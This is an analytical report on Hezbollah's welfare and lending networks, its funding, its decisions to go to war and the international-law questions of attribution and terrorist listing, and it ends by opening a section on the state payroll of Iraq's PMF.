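Hezbollah also had four hospitals in 2010. Other parties run services too, and the Future Movement had over forty clinics, more than Hezbollah. But Hezbollah also provides for an army. Its fighters reportedly earn $500 to $700 a month in cash, against a minimum wage of $312 (Houssari, 2026, *Can Hezbollah’s shadow financial network survive fresh US sanctions?*). A fighter can also expect the movement to support his family if he dies.

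### Al-Qard al-Hassan

Al-Qard al-Hassan, whose name means "the benevolent loan", dates from the 1980s. It lends cash without interest to borrowers who hand over gold, often jewelry, or find a depositor to guarantee the loan. These loans became more valuable after Lebanon's banking crisis locked people out of their deposits. AFP's *Al-Qard al-Hassan, the Hezbollah-linked financial firm targeted by Israel and the US* (2026) calls the lender a lifeline for mainly Shia communities.

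The figure of more than 300,000 clients comes from Asharq Al-Awsat's *Hezbollah Creates New Entities to Evade Pressure on Al-Qard Al-Hasan*. Alhurra, a broadcaster funded by the US government, gives unofficial figures of 200,000 borrowers, up to 100,000 depositors and $500 million in small loans in *How Does Hezbollah Re-Engineers Its Financial Arm?*. The two client counts agree, but they may come from the same source. Data leaked earlier, after a hack of the lender, showed about $500 million in deposits and $450 million in loans. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Hezbollah’s Al-Qard Al-Hassan on Verge of Bankruptcy, Depositors’ Money at Risk*, gold secured only 64 percent of those loans, which would leave roughly $160 million not backed by gold.

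People disagree about what kind of institution this is. Maha Yahya, director of the Carnegie Middle East Center, compared it to Grameen Bank, the Bangladeshi microlender that won a Nobel Peace Prize, and Ihab Hamadeh, a Hezbollah deputy, insisted that the movement makes no profit from it (both reported by Michigan Public, 2024). The US government calls it a bank in disguise. The US Treasury, in *Terrorist Financing Targeting Center Jointly Designates Hizballah Financial Institutions and Senior Officials*, says that Hezbollah moved much of its financial business there after bombing in the 2006 war destroyed most offices of Bayt al-Mal, its unofficial treasury. Lebanese banks could not openly serve a sanctioned lender, so its officials allegedly opened joint accounts in their own names and moved more than $500 million through them over about a decade.

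Both descriptions can be true, since the same office can lend against a family's jewelry and transfer Hezbollah's money. The loans also give clients a practical interest in Hezbollah's survival, because a family that has pledged its gold needs the lender to stay open long enough to return it, whatever the family thinks of Hezbollah's wars.

### Public money and private credit

Lebanon's cabinet can declare an organization a "public benefit association" by decree, which exempts it from taxes, fees and customs duties and lets it receive aid from ministries and municipalities. Other parties' charities use the same procedure. Two Hezbollah organizations, the Martyrs Foundation and Jihad al-Binaa, obtained their decrees in August 1995 and October 2000, years before Hezbollah had a minister, so Hezbollah did not need a cabinet seat to get these privileges.

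Hezbollah also benefited from having its own ministers in government. In 2014 the agriculture ministry, then under Hezbollah's Hussein al-Hajj Hassan, agreed to provide farm programs and training with Jihad al-Binaa. Khatib points out that Hezbollah could then take credit for any ministry project that went through the association. In 2011 the head of the Farmers Syndicate had accused the same minister of neglecting five farming areas where few of Hezbollah's constituents lived.

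Khatib describes something similar in health care. The health ministry funded the Martyrs Foundation, which used the support to acquire subsidized medicines, equipment and ambulances. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when people were worried about the condition of public hospitals, Hezbollah showed this equipment to the press without mentioning that the state had paid for it, and the state looked weak by comparison. Khatib's source for the funding route is a former civil servant she interviewed in 2020.

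Municipal employees also told her that Hezbollah directs the roughly 1,000 police officers of the union of municipalities in Beirut's southern suburbs, although the state pays their salaries. They said the party does this through a liaison officer who works with the head of each municipality.

State money may also help Hezbollah when Iran's money runs short. American sanctions reduced Iran's funding from 2018, while Hezbollah had to care for its many casualties from the war in Syria. A former employee of the social affairs ministry said Hezbollah persuaded the director-general, whom Khatib identifies as a Hezbollah member, to give more of the ministry's budget and services to Hezbollah's constituents. A Lebanese newspaper investigated the allegation in 2019.

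A party can also gain credit for public services it doesn't run by controlling who gets them. Any Lebanese citizen was entitled to have the state pay 85 percent of a hospital bill, but the state paid hospitals late. *Informal politics and inequity of access to health care in Lebanon* (Chen and Cammett, 2012) found that some hospitals turned away patients who could not show that they had money or a voucher from a powerful politician. Patients who got in with a party's help had reason to thank the party for something the law already promised them.

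### Who gets help

Cammett, an American political scientist, has done some of the most detailed research on this question. She and Issar mapped 480 clinics, 164 hospitals and 1,393 private schools. Lebanon has not held a census since 1932, so they used voter registration to estimate the religious makeup of each neighborhood or village. They also drew on more than 300 interviews with officials, providers and beneficiaries.

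The median Hezbollah institution was in a place where 98.4 percent of registered voters were Shia, while the median Future Movement institution was in a place where 58.3 percent were Sunni. Some of this gap reflects where people live, because Shia communities are more concentrated than Sunni ones. Cammett and Issar tried to account for this with a statistical model that included each place's sectarian diversity, on a scale from 0 for a single sect towards 1 as more sects share a place. A rise of 0.1 on that scale reduced the odds of finding a Hezbollah institution rather than a Future one by about 33 percent.

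The model does not entirely solve the problem, because a party that simply built near its own community would produce a similar pattern if that community lived in less mixed places. But Hezbollah did not build everywhere Shia lived. It long neglected a string of mostly Shia villages in Jbeil, north of Beirut, where it was not interested in contesting elections.

Cammett and Issar attribute the difference to how each party competes. Lebanese voters at the time chose candidates for every seat in their district, including those reserved for other sects, so a party that relied on elections had reason to help people outside its own community. Hezbollah also relied on protests and fighting, which required a smaller number of very committed people, so it concentrated its benefits on them. In 2009 it ran candidates in only six of the twelve districts with Shia seats, while the Future Movement ran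 in twelve of the thirteen with Sunni seats. The written rules of some Hezbollah programs give priority to fighters and the families of "martyrs".

Chen and Cammett analyzed a national survey of 1,789 adults from spring 2008, in which about a third of respondents said they had received financial help with health care. Eight other questions covered political activity, such as party membership and volunteering. After allowing for age, sex, wealth, education and religiosity, the most active people had four times the odds of receiving help as the least active. For a woman in her forties, the probability rose from 31 percent to 58 percent. Volunteers and party members were noticeably more likely to receive help, but voting alone made no significant difference.

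These results combine all of Lebanon's parties, and the figures for Hezbollah alone are less striking. Among the 121 people who said they supported it, 34 percent had received health aid, compared with 31 percent of people who supported no party. With so few respondents, that gap could easily be due to chance. The share was 53 percent among Future's supporters and 75 percent among Amal's, though only 48 people said they supported Amal. People who called themselves Hezbollah supporters apparently got little extra help with medical bills. That fits the idea that Hezbollah saves its benefits for a committed core, but the survey includes too few people from that core to test it.

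### Do services buy loyalty?

Chen and Cammett think people usually become supporters before they receive help, rather than being won over by it. People who had volunteered in the 2005 election had about twice the odds of reporting aid in 2008, and it seems unlikely that they volunteered because they expected to fall ill three years later. A resident of the southern suburbs told the researchers that people who don't support Hezbollah don't ask it for services because they know they will get little.

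This is reasonable evidence that parties rewarded activists with aid, but there are other possible explanations. Someone might have volunteered in 2005 out of gratitude for earlier help, as Chen and Cammett acknowledge. The survey also cannot distinguish people who joined out of belief and were later rewarded from those who joined hoping for a reward. Piety did not predict who received aid, so parties were not simply helping the devout, but belief may still explain why people became active.

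Hezbollah had less Iranian money after 2018, and Lebanon's economy collapsed in 2019. Yet Hezbollah, Amal and their allies won every Shia seat in 2022. If voters had backed them only in return for services, cuts would probably have lost them some votes. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because public services were collapsing too, and a reduced benefit may have mattered more to families with nothing else. Voters could also have supported the two parties for protection, or because they saw no credible Shia alternative.

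Services probably tie different people to Hezbollah in different ways. Pay and welfare reward fighters and their families for loyalty and help them afford to stay. Help is less certain for the wider constituency, and belief or fear of Israel may matter more to them, although those who rely on the movement for a loan or a hospital bed have more to lose by falling out with it.

### Where the money comes from

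Most of the public figures for Hezbollah's income come from the US Treasury, which publishes them to justify sanctions and rarely shows the underlying evidence. Its largest recent estimate is that Iran's Revolutionary Guards have sent Hezbollah more than $1 billion since January 2025. The Jerusalem Post and *U.S. Moves Against Hezbollah Operatives Exploiting Lebanon’s Cash-Based Economy*, an article on the website of Kataeb, a rival Lebanese party, both repeat the Treasury's estimate, so they don't independently confirm it.

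The money allegedly arrives through exchange houses and couriers. In August 2026 the Treasury described people carrying cash on commercial flights between Iran, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Lebanon, and said the network had moved hundreds of millions of dollars (Iran Watch's *U.S. Sanctions Smuggling Network for Qods Force and Hizballah*). Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Hizballah-Linked Charity and Gold Smuggling Network Under 'Operation Economic Outcast'* (2026) mentions one such courier, who was arrested at Beirut airport in February 2025 with $2.5 million in his hand luggage. Carrying $1 billion would take 400 such trips, so couriers can hardly be the only route.

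Businesses supply some of the rest. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Network Diverting Funds to Benefit Hizballah* estimated in March 2026 that one network of companies in six countries had diverted more than $100 million since 2020. Public contracts have also helped. Khatib cites Sama, a firm tied to the movement, which held the local broadcasting rights to the 2014 football World Cup. The government reportedly gave the firm $3 million so that public television could show the matches. There was no public tender. Politicians from rival parties attended the company's conference before the next tournament.

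Hezbollah also receives cash from Shia communities abroad, which Khatib says other Lebanese parties do not, but she does not estimate the amount. Its income from smuggling is just as uncertain. One eyewitness told her that smugglers used false agriculture ministry paperwork to ship illegal drugs as seeds. If the Treasury's figures are roughly right, Iran gives Hezbollah far more in a year than that one business network has earned in six years. Hezbollah can raise some money without Iran, but probably not enough to pay an army and rebuild towns.

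### Rebuilding after the wars

Hezbollah's wars with Israel since 2023 have damaged or destroyed more than 290,000 homes, by the authorities' provisional count, mostly where its constituents live. In December 2024, Hezbollah announced $77 million in aid for displaced people, calling it a gift from the Iranian people and Hezbollah. Al-Qard al-Hassan, which handled compensation, soon postponed payments until 10 February, citing technical and procedural problems. L'Orient Today's *Al-Qard al-Hassan's setback a reflection of Hezbollah's difficulties* described the shock among supporters who had lost everything.

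After the 2026 war, Hezbollah waited until October to announce new housing aid. People whose homes are destroyed, uninhabitable or in occupied areas can receive up to $14,000 a year, in four installments, if they have nowhere else to live. Naharnet's *Hezbollah begins distributing aid to those displaced by war* (2026) reported the first payments in Nabatieh on 2 November. Hezbollah did not say how many people would receive money or where it came from. At the full rate, a sum like the $77 million announced in 2024 would house 5,500 families for a year, with no money left for rebuilding.

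Al-Qard al-Hassan is also much less able to deliver the money. In July 2025 Lebanon's central bank barred banks and financial institutions from dealing with it, as L'Orient Today's *BDL ban on al-Qard al-Hassan* reported. In March 2026 Israel bombed its branches and said it had struck about thirty. In *Lebanon*, a statement issued that month, Amnesty International said the branches were not lawful military targets and called for a war crimes investigation. L'Orient Today's *Struck once again, will al-Qard al-Hassan be able to recover this time?* (2026) counted at least twelve destroyed and concluded that the lender could no longer operate publicly. AFP reported a few days later that it was still operating, which suggests that it was doing some of its business out of public view.

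The government has moved more slowly. In June 2026 the justice minister referred the lender to prosecutors, according to sources quoted in the Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad. Reports conflict on whether the lender still has a license. Unnamed sources told The Jerusalem Post that the interior ministry had canceled its permits at the beginning of 2026, but at the end of June the U.S. Treasury still said it was operating under a ministry license. In October, Libnanews' *Al Qard Al Hassan devant la justice* (2026) reported that court proceedings had begun and that the ministry was waiting for their outcome. Hezbollah has set up a licensed company to take over part of the lending, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, so closing the original lender might not end the loans.

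On 18 November, the United States also sanctioned Ta'awanu, a charity that provides emergency aid in southern Lebanon (Shalal, 2026, *US sanctions Hezbollah-linked charity in push against Iran's proxies, Treasury says*). The Treasury accuses the charity of channeling donations to Hezbollah and giving the group a pretext to operate in areas that the Lebanese army is supposed to clear of Hezbollah fighters.

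FDD's *Squeezing Al-Qard Al-Hassan Could Weaken Hezbollah's Chances of Survival* (2026), from a Washington think tank that campaigns for pressure on Iran, argues that if Hezbollah cannot repair Shia areas, their residents may abandon it. Hezbollah would then lose the popular support that has made governments afraid to disarm it. But people who lose aid may instead blame those who cut it off. Naim Qassem, Hezbollah's leader, already tells them that Washington wants to stop the movement from providing social services.

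Recent evidence of Shia opinion is mixed. In July 2026, residents near Tyre reportedly persuaded Hezbollah not to open a new branch of Al-Qard al-Hassan because they feared it would attract an Israeli strike. This account comes from an Israeli news site (Ben Ari, 2026, *'A ticking time bomb'*), and the residents' objection doesn't show that they reject Hezbollah. On 4 December, demonstrators across Lebanon answered Hezbollah's call for a "day of rage" against the government's decisions on weapons transfers, according to *Hezbollah warns of ‘surprises’ as clashes with Lebanese army continue* (Houssari, 2026). Hezbollah can evidently still mobilize its committed supporters, but the protests don't show what the much larger number of Shia who stayed home think.

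## How can a movement run its own wars, and who answers for them?

Hezbollah's leaders have taken the movement to war four times since 2006 without asking the Lebanese cabinet, although the movement had ministers in the cabinet each time. Lebanese governments made this easier by endorsing "the resistance" in their policy statements until 2025. Lebanon suffered most of the damage, but it is probably not responsible for Hezbollah's attacks under international law, because it does not direct the group's fighters. Iran may be responsible for some of the attacks, depending on how closely its officers controlled particular operations. Governments disagree about whether Lebanon's weakness entitles other states to strike Hezbollah on Lebanese soil and whether the whole movement belongs on a terrorist list.

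### The license for Hezbollah's weapons

Hezbollah escaped the Taif Agreement's order to disband by calling itself a resistance to Israeli occupation. Lebanese governments then repeated this claim in the policy statements that each new cabinet presents to parliament before a vote of confidence. Long War Journal's *Lebanon's new government, the absent "resistance" Clause, and Hezbollah's fate* (2025) translates the relevant passages from 1989 onward. Some are contradictory. In December 1990, for example, Omar Karami's government promised to dissolve all militias, then confirmed the Lebanese people's right to "lawful national resistance".

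Israel's withdrawal from the south in May 2000 should have weakened the argument. Hezbollah and the government replied that Israel still occupied the Shebaa Farms, a small area beside the Golan Heights that both consider Lebanese. According to Khatib, some residents say the land is Syrian. The United Nations certified that year that Israel had left Lebanon.

UN Security Council Resolution 1559, adopted in September 2004, called for all Lebanese and non-Lebanese militias to disband and disarm. Resolution 1701, which set the terms for ending the 2006 war, repeated the demand. It also required that only the Lebanese army and UN peacekeepers carry arms between the Israeli border and the Litani river. But neither disarmament clause mentions Hezbollah by name, and Lebanese governments interpreted the clause in Resolution 1701 as not applying to the group.

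Hezbollah won its strongest endorsement after the fighting of May 2008. The new cabinet affirmed Lebanon's right, "through its people, army, and resistance", to recover the Shebaa Farms and other disputed land and to defend itself against any aggression. The governments of 2009 and 2011 repeated the phrase. The 2009 statement also said that security and military authority should belong exclusively to the state.

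Khatib calls the formula a de facto change to the constitution, because it gave Hezbollah a right to use weapons but no duties in return. The formula put the resistance beside the army instead of under it, and did not specify who could order Hezbollah to fight or to stop. It also made it harder to disarm Hezbollah and absorb its fighters into the army through the programs usually used for militias.

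The formula was never law. Wissam Lahham, a constitutional lawyer, said in The New Arab's *For first time in 20 years, Lebanon drops 'armed resistance'* (2025) that a policy statement binds neither the courts nor state institutions. He added that "resistance" was deliberately vague and could refer to the Lebanese people in general. Because of that vagueness, politicians who disliked Hezbollah could accept the word even if Hezbollah treated it as permission.

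Cabinets dropped the three-part formula in 2014, when Tammam Salam's government referred instead to the right of Lebanese citizens to resist occupation. The texts in Long War Journal show that official statements no longer used the formula, although Hezbollah kept invoking it and Khatib's 2021 paper describes it as still in force. In February 2025, Nawaf Salam's government dropped the word "resistance" too. It repeated Taif's promise to liberate Lebanese land and added that the state would impose its sovereignty "exclusively through its own forces".

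Hezbollah's deputies voted for that government anyway. Mohammad Raad, their parliamentary leader, pointed to a clause on Lebanon's right to self-defense, which he interpreted as a right of the Lebanese people.

### Four decisions for war

On 12 July 2006, Hezbollah fighters crossed into Israel, killed three soldiers and captured two more to exchange for Lebanese prisoners. Fouad Siniora's government told the United Nations that it had not known about the raid and did not endorse it. A year earlier, the government's policy statement had called the resistance "a just and natural expression" of the people's right to liberate their land. Several Lebanese politicians later said Nasrallah had assured them of a quiet summer.

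Israel held the Lebanese government responsible and bombed Beirut's airport the next day. The war lasted 34 days and killed about 1,100 people in Lebanon, most of them civilians, and about 160 Israelis. That August, Nasrallah said he would not have ordered the capture if he had known it would lead to such a war.

The second decision was to fight in Syria's civil war. In June 2012 Lebanon's main parties, including Hezbollah, agreed to keep the country out of regional conflicts, and the government called its policy on Syria "dissociation". In May 2013 Nasrallah announced that Hezbollah was fighting for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. He presented this as defending Lebanon against Sunni jihadists. Khatib points out that the formula's reference to "any aggression" was broad enough for Hezbollah to justify the intervention this way, although the intervention contradicted the government's policy.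 She adds that Hezbollah's fighters crossed the border daily and the army let them pass.

By most outside counts, well over a thousand Hezbollah fighters died in Syria. Jihadists also retaliated inside Lebanon, and in November 2015 suicide bombers killed more than forty people in Beirut's southern suburbs.

Hezbollah made its third decision on 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas attacked Israel, when it fired on Israeli positions in the Shebaa Farms. Nasrallah said he was supporting the Palestinians in Gaza. Lebanon had no president, and its caretaker prime minister, Najib Mikati, said he was trying to keep the country out of the war. For eleven months the fighting stayed mostly near the border. Israel escalated in September 2024, and soon killed Nasrallah and invaded southern Lebanon.

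That war killed some 5,000 Hezbollah fighters, according to *Hezbollah pays steep price in battle to reverse its fortunes* (Bassam, Gebeily and Perry, 2026). The World Bank estimated that the war cost Lebanon $14 billion.

More is known about how Hezbollah made the fourth decision. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on Saturday, 28 February 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Just after midnight on Monday, Hezbollah fired rockets and drones at a missile-defense site near Haifa. In a statement quoted by China Daily (2026), it said it was avenging Khamenei and defending Lebanon.

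Two politicians close to Hezbollah and a Lebanese security official told Bassam, Gebeily and colleagues (2026, *Hezbollah's entry into Iran crisis deepens its isolation at home*) that the movement's top bodies, the Shura Council and the Jihad Council, had agreed on the attack without telling most of its political leaders. In the week before the war, Hezbollah assured Berri that it would not retaliate for attacks on Iran. Berri passed this assurance on to President Joseph Aoun, and afterward felt that Hezbollah had "fooled" him.

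The government had repeatedly said that it did not want to be drawn into the war (Al-Monitor, 2026). The prime minister warned that the rocket fire on Israel endangered Lebanon and gave Israel a pretext for more strikes (Naharnet, *Salam calls rocket fire on Israel 'irresponsible and suspicious'*, 2026). Hezbollah's health minister objected to his colleagues' demand for accountability, telling Reuters, "The resistance is not to be held accountable."

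By early May, Israel had occupied a strip of southern Lebanon up to 10 kilometers deep and displaced hundreds of thousands of people, mostly Shia. It had announced the deaths of 17 of its soldiers in Lebanon and two civilians in northern Israel. By 5 November, the Lebanese health ministry had counted 4,390 deaths since 2 March and 8,957 since October 2023, according to the television channel MTV Lebanon.

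The two totals leave 4,567 deaths for the previous war and the truce that followed. This is fewer than the 5,000 fighters reportedly killed in that war alone, even though the ministry also counts civilians. Either the ministry missed many fighters or the estimate of 5,000 is too high. Two Hezbollah officials and a third source told Reuters that the ministry's figures for 2026 omitted many fighters.

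### How far Hezbollah decides apart from Iran

The 2026 attack seems to support those who call Hezbollah a proxy, since Hezbollah went to war within two days of the killing of Iran's leader. By then it also depended heavily on Iran. Reuters (2026) reported that Hezbollah had a monthly budget of $50 million for rearming and paying its fighters, most of it from Iran.

Iran had also rebuilt Hezbollah's command. According to *How Iran's IRGC rebooted Hezbollah to be ready for war*, a Reuters investigation carried by Ynetnews, officers of Iran's Revolutionary Guards arrived soon after the ceasefire of November 2024. One source said about 100 came. The officers replaced Hezbollah's hierarchy with small units that knew little about each other's operations, so that Israeli intelligence would learn less from any one unit. They also planned simultaneous missile attacks from Iran and Lebanon, the first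 of which took place on 11 March 2026.

In August the U.S. Treasury amended its terrorist designation of Hezbollah to say that the group serves Iran under the command of the Quds Force, the Guards' foreign operations branch. A sanctions document is weaker evidence than the accounts of Iranian officers on the ground. But a Lebanese security source told Reuters he believed the Iranians were helping Hezbollah pace the war and were not involved in the details of choosing targets.

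Hezbollah also had its own reasons to fight. It had held its fire during the 15-month truce while Israel continued to kill its members. One of its deputies, Ibrahim al-Moussawi, said the group saw a chance to break that cycle and denied that it was acting for Iran. More than a dozen Hezbollah officials told Bassam and colleagues that joining the war might force the United States and Iran to include Lebanon in their talks and lead to a better ceasefire.

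For a short time this seemed to work. *Going Over the Brink* (Grieco, Saade and Slingbaum, 2026) counts 1,155 Hezbollah attacks between 15 April and 14 June, or about 19 a day. On 15 June the United States and Iran announced a framework agreement that included an end to military operations in Lebanon. The paper argues that Hezbollah's campaign gave Tehran the leverage to insist on that term. Its data, mostly from Hezbollah's statements and media reports, show how often Hezbollah attacked but not who decided the pace. By 9 July the agreement was falling apart.

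The earlier wars do not settle the question either. The 2006 raid had a local purpose, and Nasrallah's regret suggests he misjudged Israel's response and was not following an Iranian plan for war. Subhi al-Tufayli, a former Hezbollah leader turned critic, said the decision to fight in Syria was Iran's. But Hezbollah also needed Assad, because Iranian weapons reached it through Syria. The front Hezbollah opened in October 2023 helped an ally it shared with Iran.

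In all four cases, Hezbollah could have been obeying Iran or agreeing with it. A better test would be a war that only one of them wanted. The closest example is the Twelve-Day War between Israel and Iran in June 2025, when Hezbollah did not fire. This might show independence, but Hezbollah was weak at the time and Iran may not have asked for help.

Hezbollah's leaders have probably chosen when and how to fight most of the time, within an alliance they do not question, but they have probably had less freedom since 2024. Their promises are a poor guide to what they will do. Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Tehran to Beirut* (November 2026) described reports that Lebanese officials had been told Hezbollah would stay out of any future war for Iran. Berri had heard much the same before the attack in March.

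### When a group's acts count as a state's

Attribution rules decide when an armed group's acts count as the acts of a state. The usual source is a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts treat many of the articles as binding custom, although they are not a treaty. Four of the articles are relevant here.

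| Article | Acts that count as the state's | Hezbollah and Lebanon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Acts of state organs, such as ministries, parliament and the army | Includes official acts of its ministers |
| 5 | Acts of other bodies that the law empowers to use governmental authority, when they use it | No law gives its fighters this authority |
| 8 | Acts of people who follow the state's instructions or act under its direction or control | The cabinet does not direct its fighters |
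| 11 | Acts that the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | Governments disowned the attacks of 2006 and 2026 |

A political party is not a state organ, even when it is in government, so Hezbollah's speeches and election campaigns are not Lebanon's acts. But Lebanon is responsible for what Hezbollah's ministers do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority. Khatib cites a leaked 2010 document from the research group Stratfor alleging that an agriculture minister from Hezbollah had supplied the movement with fertilizer for making explosives. If he did this as minister, Lebanon would be responsible for the supply, though not automatically for every attack in which Hezbollah used the explosives.

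Hezbollah's fighters are a harder case because Article 5 requires authority granted by law, which Iraq's PMF has. Between 2008 and 2014, Lebanese governments described the resistance as one of the means through which Lebanon would exercise its own rights. These policy statements resemble a grant of authority, but they don't meet the article's requirement because they aren't law.

The endorsements can still matter for other legal questions. A commission of inquiry appointed by the UN Human Rights Council treated the 2006 war as an international conflict to which Lebanon was a party, even though the Lebanese army took little part. In reaching that finding, it considered the government's description of Hezbollah as a national resistance. The finding concerned which laws of war applied and did not make Lebanon responsible for the raid.

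Article 11 applies only when a state adopts the particular act. General praise is not enough. In the best-known example, militants seized the American embassy in Iran in 1979, and the International Court of Justice ruled that the occupation became Iran's own act once Khomeini had endorsed it and decided to keep the hostages. By contrast, Siniora and Salam disowned Hezbollah's attacks.

Iran's responsibility depends mainly on Article 8, and courts have used two tests of control:

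- **Effective control.** The International Court of Justice set this test in 1986, in a case about the contras, rebels whom the United States supported in Nicaragua. The United States had financed, trained and armed them and helped select targets. The court held that this was not enough to make their abuses American acts, because the United States had to control the specific operations in which the abuses occurred.
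- **Overall control.** The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this looser test in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. A state has overall control of an organized armed group if it supports the group and also helps organize, coordinate or plan its military actions. It need not order each operation.

In 2007 the International Court of Justice kept effective control as the test for state responsibility. It said that overall control might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international, which is a separate question.

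If Reuters' sources are right, Iran's role since 2024 probably amounts to overall control, since Iran pays Hezbollah, and Iranian officers reorganized its force and planned some of its attacks. A court would have to find effective control separately for each operation. The strongest case is the joint missile attack of 11 March 2026, because Iranian officers reportedly planned it, although a court would also want to know who directed the launch. If Iran only helped set the pace of the rest of the war, most of Hezbollah's other attacks would not meet the effective control test.

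The American designation sets a standard that is much easier to meet. L'Orient Today reported that it lists several possible links to the Quds Force, including acting for its benefit. A group can act for the force's benefit without taking orders from it.

Lebanon may still be responsible for failing to stop attacks from its territory. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. A government that could have stopped an attack and did not try may have breached this duty, even if the attack was not its own act. The law is less clear about how much a government must do when intervening might start a civil war.

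Hezbollah has duties under the laws of war, and courts can try its members for war crimes. But the UN Charter's ban on using force applies to states, and only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice. No international court can try the movement itself for starting a war.

### Can other states strike Hezbollah in Lebanon?

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". The United States, Israel and several other governments argue that this allows a state to strike an armed group in another country if that country's government is unwilling or unable to stop the group's attacks. The United States used this argument in 2014 to justify bombing the Islamic State in Syria without Syria's consent. Supporters of the argument say that a country under rocket fire cannot be expected to wait for a government that cannot act.

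Opponents, including Mexico and Brazil, object that the host state has not attacked anyone and that the UN Charter protects its territory. They also fear that the state using force will decide for itself whether the host has done enough. In a 2004 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice described self-defense as a response to an attack by another state. A year later, it declined to decide whether large-scale attacks by irregular forces could also justify self-defense, so the law remains unsettled.

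The distinction between Hezbollah and Lebanon affects which targets are lawful. Even if the argument is valid, Israel may use only necessary and proportionate force, and only against Hezbollah. To treat the Lebanese state as the attacker, Israel would need to show that Hezbollah's acts were Lebanon's. Israel took roughly that position in 2006, when it blamed the Lebanese government for Hezbollah's raid. Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, accepted that Israel had a right to defend itself but condemned its excessive use of force.

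In March 2026 Israel's military chief, Eyal Zamir, instead said that Hezbollah was "fully responsible" for any escalation. That position fits a campaign against Hezbollah, but it makes damage to the rest of Lebanon harder to justify. Israel says the zone it occupies protects northern Israel from militants based in civilian areas. It has also demolished villages there and would have to show that the demolitions were necessary too.

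Lebanon's change of policy in 2025 does not help it much under this argument. The government became more willing to disarm Hezbollah but was still unable to, and either unwillingness or inability is enough.

### One organization or two?

The United States has listed all of Hezbollah as a foreign terrorist organization since 1997. The European Union lists only its "military wing", which it added in July 2013 after Bulgaria linked Hezbollah to a bombing in Burgas that killed five Israeli tourists and their driver. Naharnet reported that the EU announced at the same time that the listing would not prevent dialogue with any of Lebanon's political parties or affect aid to the country.

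That announcement suggests the main reason for the division was that European governments wanted to keep working with Lebanese cabinets that included Hezbollah. EU law also forbids making funds available to a listed group, directly or indirectly, so listing the whole movement could have complicated aid to any ministry it ran. France has gone further and dealt directly with Hezbollah during political crises in Lebanon, according to Gaston.

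EU law does not require the list to separate a movement's armed wing from its political one. The Polish text of the 2026 list, published by the legal database Inforlex (2026), names Hamas together with its armed brigades, even though Hamas is also a political movement, but it still names "Hizballah Military Wing". Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/455* (2026), any change to the list needs a unanimous vote, so one member state can preserve the distinction.

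The EU has blacklisted only part of Hezbollah, but it has been stricter with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which support the movement. Iran Watch's *EU Terrorist List* (2026) records that the EU listed the Guards in full on 19 February 2026. This is an exception to Gaston's 2021 argument that governments are generally more reluctant to blacklist another state's institutions than a hybrid actor.

Hezbollah's own leaders reject the distinction between a military and a political wing. Naim Qassem, then deputy leader, said in 2012 that the movement had no separate wings and that all its members served the resistance. After the EU's decision in 2013, Nasrallah joked that he might choose Hezbollah's next ministers from the military wing. Britain abandoned the distinction in 2019 and banned the whole movement, and Germany banned all its activities the following year.

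Hezbollah benefits from presenting itself as united, since this discourages foreign governments from trying to win over its politicians. Its decision to attack in March 2026 shows both the unity and its limits. Most of the political leaders did not know about the attack, so they may have had no part in planning it. But the Shura Council, which leads both the political and military sides of the movement, helped make the decision.

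This could become a practical problem for the EU. Rules it adopted in February 2026 allow it to sanction leading members of listed groups. If it sanctioned the leaders of Hezbollah's military wing, it would have to decide whether to include Qassem, who also leads the party.

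## What happens when the state puts the militias on its payroll?

Iraq has paid its mostly Shia militias from the state budget for about a decade, and a 2016 law made them part of the armed forces. The fighters gained salaries and legal protection, and the state became answerable for them, but the militias' leaders kept most of the control over them. In 2026 Prime Minister Ali al-Zaidi promised to disarm the groups by 30 September, then moved the target to 30 June 2027. Two of the hardest-line groups still refuse to disarm. Sudan gave a militia similar legal status in 2017 and gave its commander one of the top posts in the state in 2019. The militia went to war with the army in 2023.

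### From a call to arms to Law 40

In June 2014 the Islamic State captured Mosul and soon held about a third of Iraq. As the army collapsed, Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the country's most senior Shia cleric, called on Iraqi men to enlist in the state's security forces. Mansour recounts that thousands instead joined existing armed groups. Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki, who had relied on seven of these groups before the crisis, placed them all under a new body, the PMF Commission.

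The state gave legal status to militias it had not created. Most of the PMF's leading figures came from two older networks, one that exiles built in Iran in the 1980s and one that developed inside Iraq in the 1990s. Sistani has never recognized the PMF, although its groups used his ruling to recruit and later cited it when protesters accused them of killings.

In November 2016 parliament passed Law 40, which made the PMF "an independent military formation as part of the Iraqi armed forces" and linked it to the prime minister, as commander-in-chief, bypassing the defense ministry. The law also helped the militias with a constitutional problem, since Iraq's 2005 constitution bans militias outside the armed forces.

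The same law required PMF members to cut their ties to political parties, and a 2015 law had already barred parties from having armed wings. The groups got around both laws by using different names for their parties and their armed wings. Asaib Ahl al-Haq, one of the largest groups, runs in elections as Sadiqoun, and Qais al-Khazali led both.

The PMF had more than 150,000 personnel and a budget of $2.6 billion in 2020. The three-year budget that parliament passed in 2023 raised these figures to about 238,000 posts and around $3.5 billion a year. The PMF's parties have also done well in elections. In November 2025, Sadiqoun won 27 of the 329 seats in parliament, up from 15 in 2018. Badr, the oldest of the groups, won about 20, and a party tied to Kataib Hezbollah won six, up from none in 2018.

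These parties wanted a stronger law. A bill that reached its second reading in July 2025 would have replaced Law 40, given the PMF's chairman the rank of minister and set up a military academy for the force. The United States objected that the bill would entrench Iranian influence, and the government had withdrawn it by the end of that summer without a final vote.

### Who decides who gets paid

A state that pays soldiers can usually stop paying those who disobey. Mansour traced how PMF salaries actually moved around 2020, and the finance ministry had no way to do this:

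1. Each registered brigade's accountant sent a list of names to the PMF Commission.
2. Two officials at the commission reviewed the list on paper, but senior PMF leaders decided which groups received money.
3. The commission sent the finance ministry a total without any names.
4. The ministry checked that the total matched the budget and asked the central bank to send the money to the commission's accounts.
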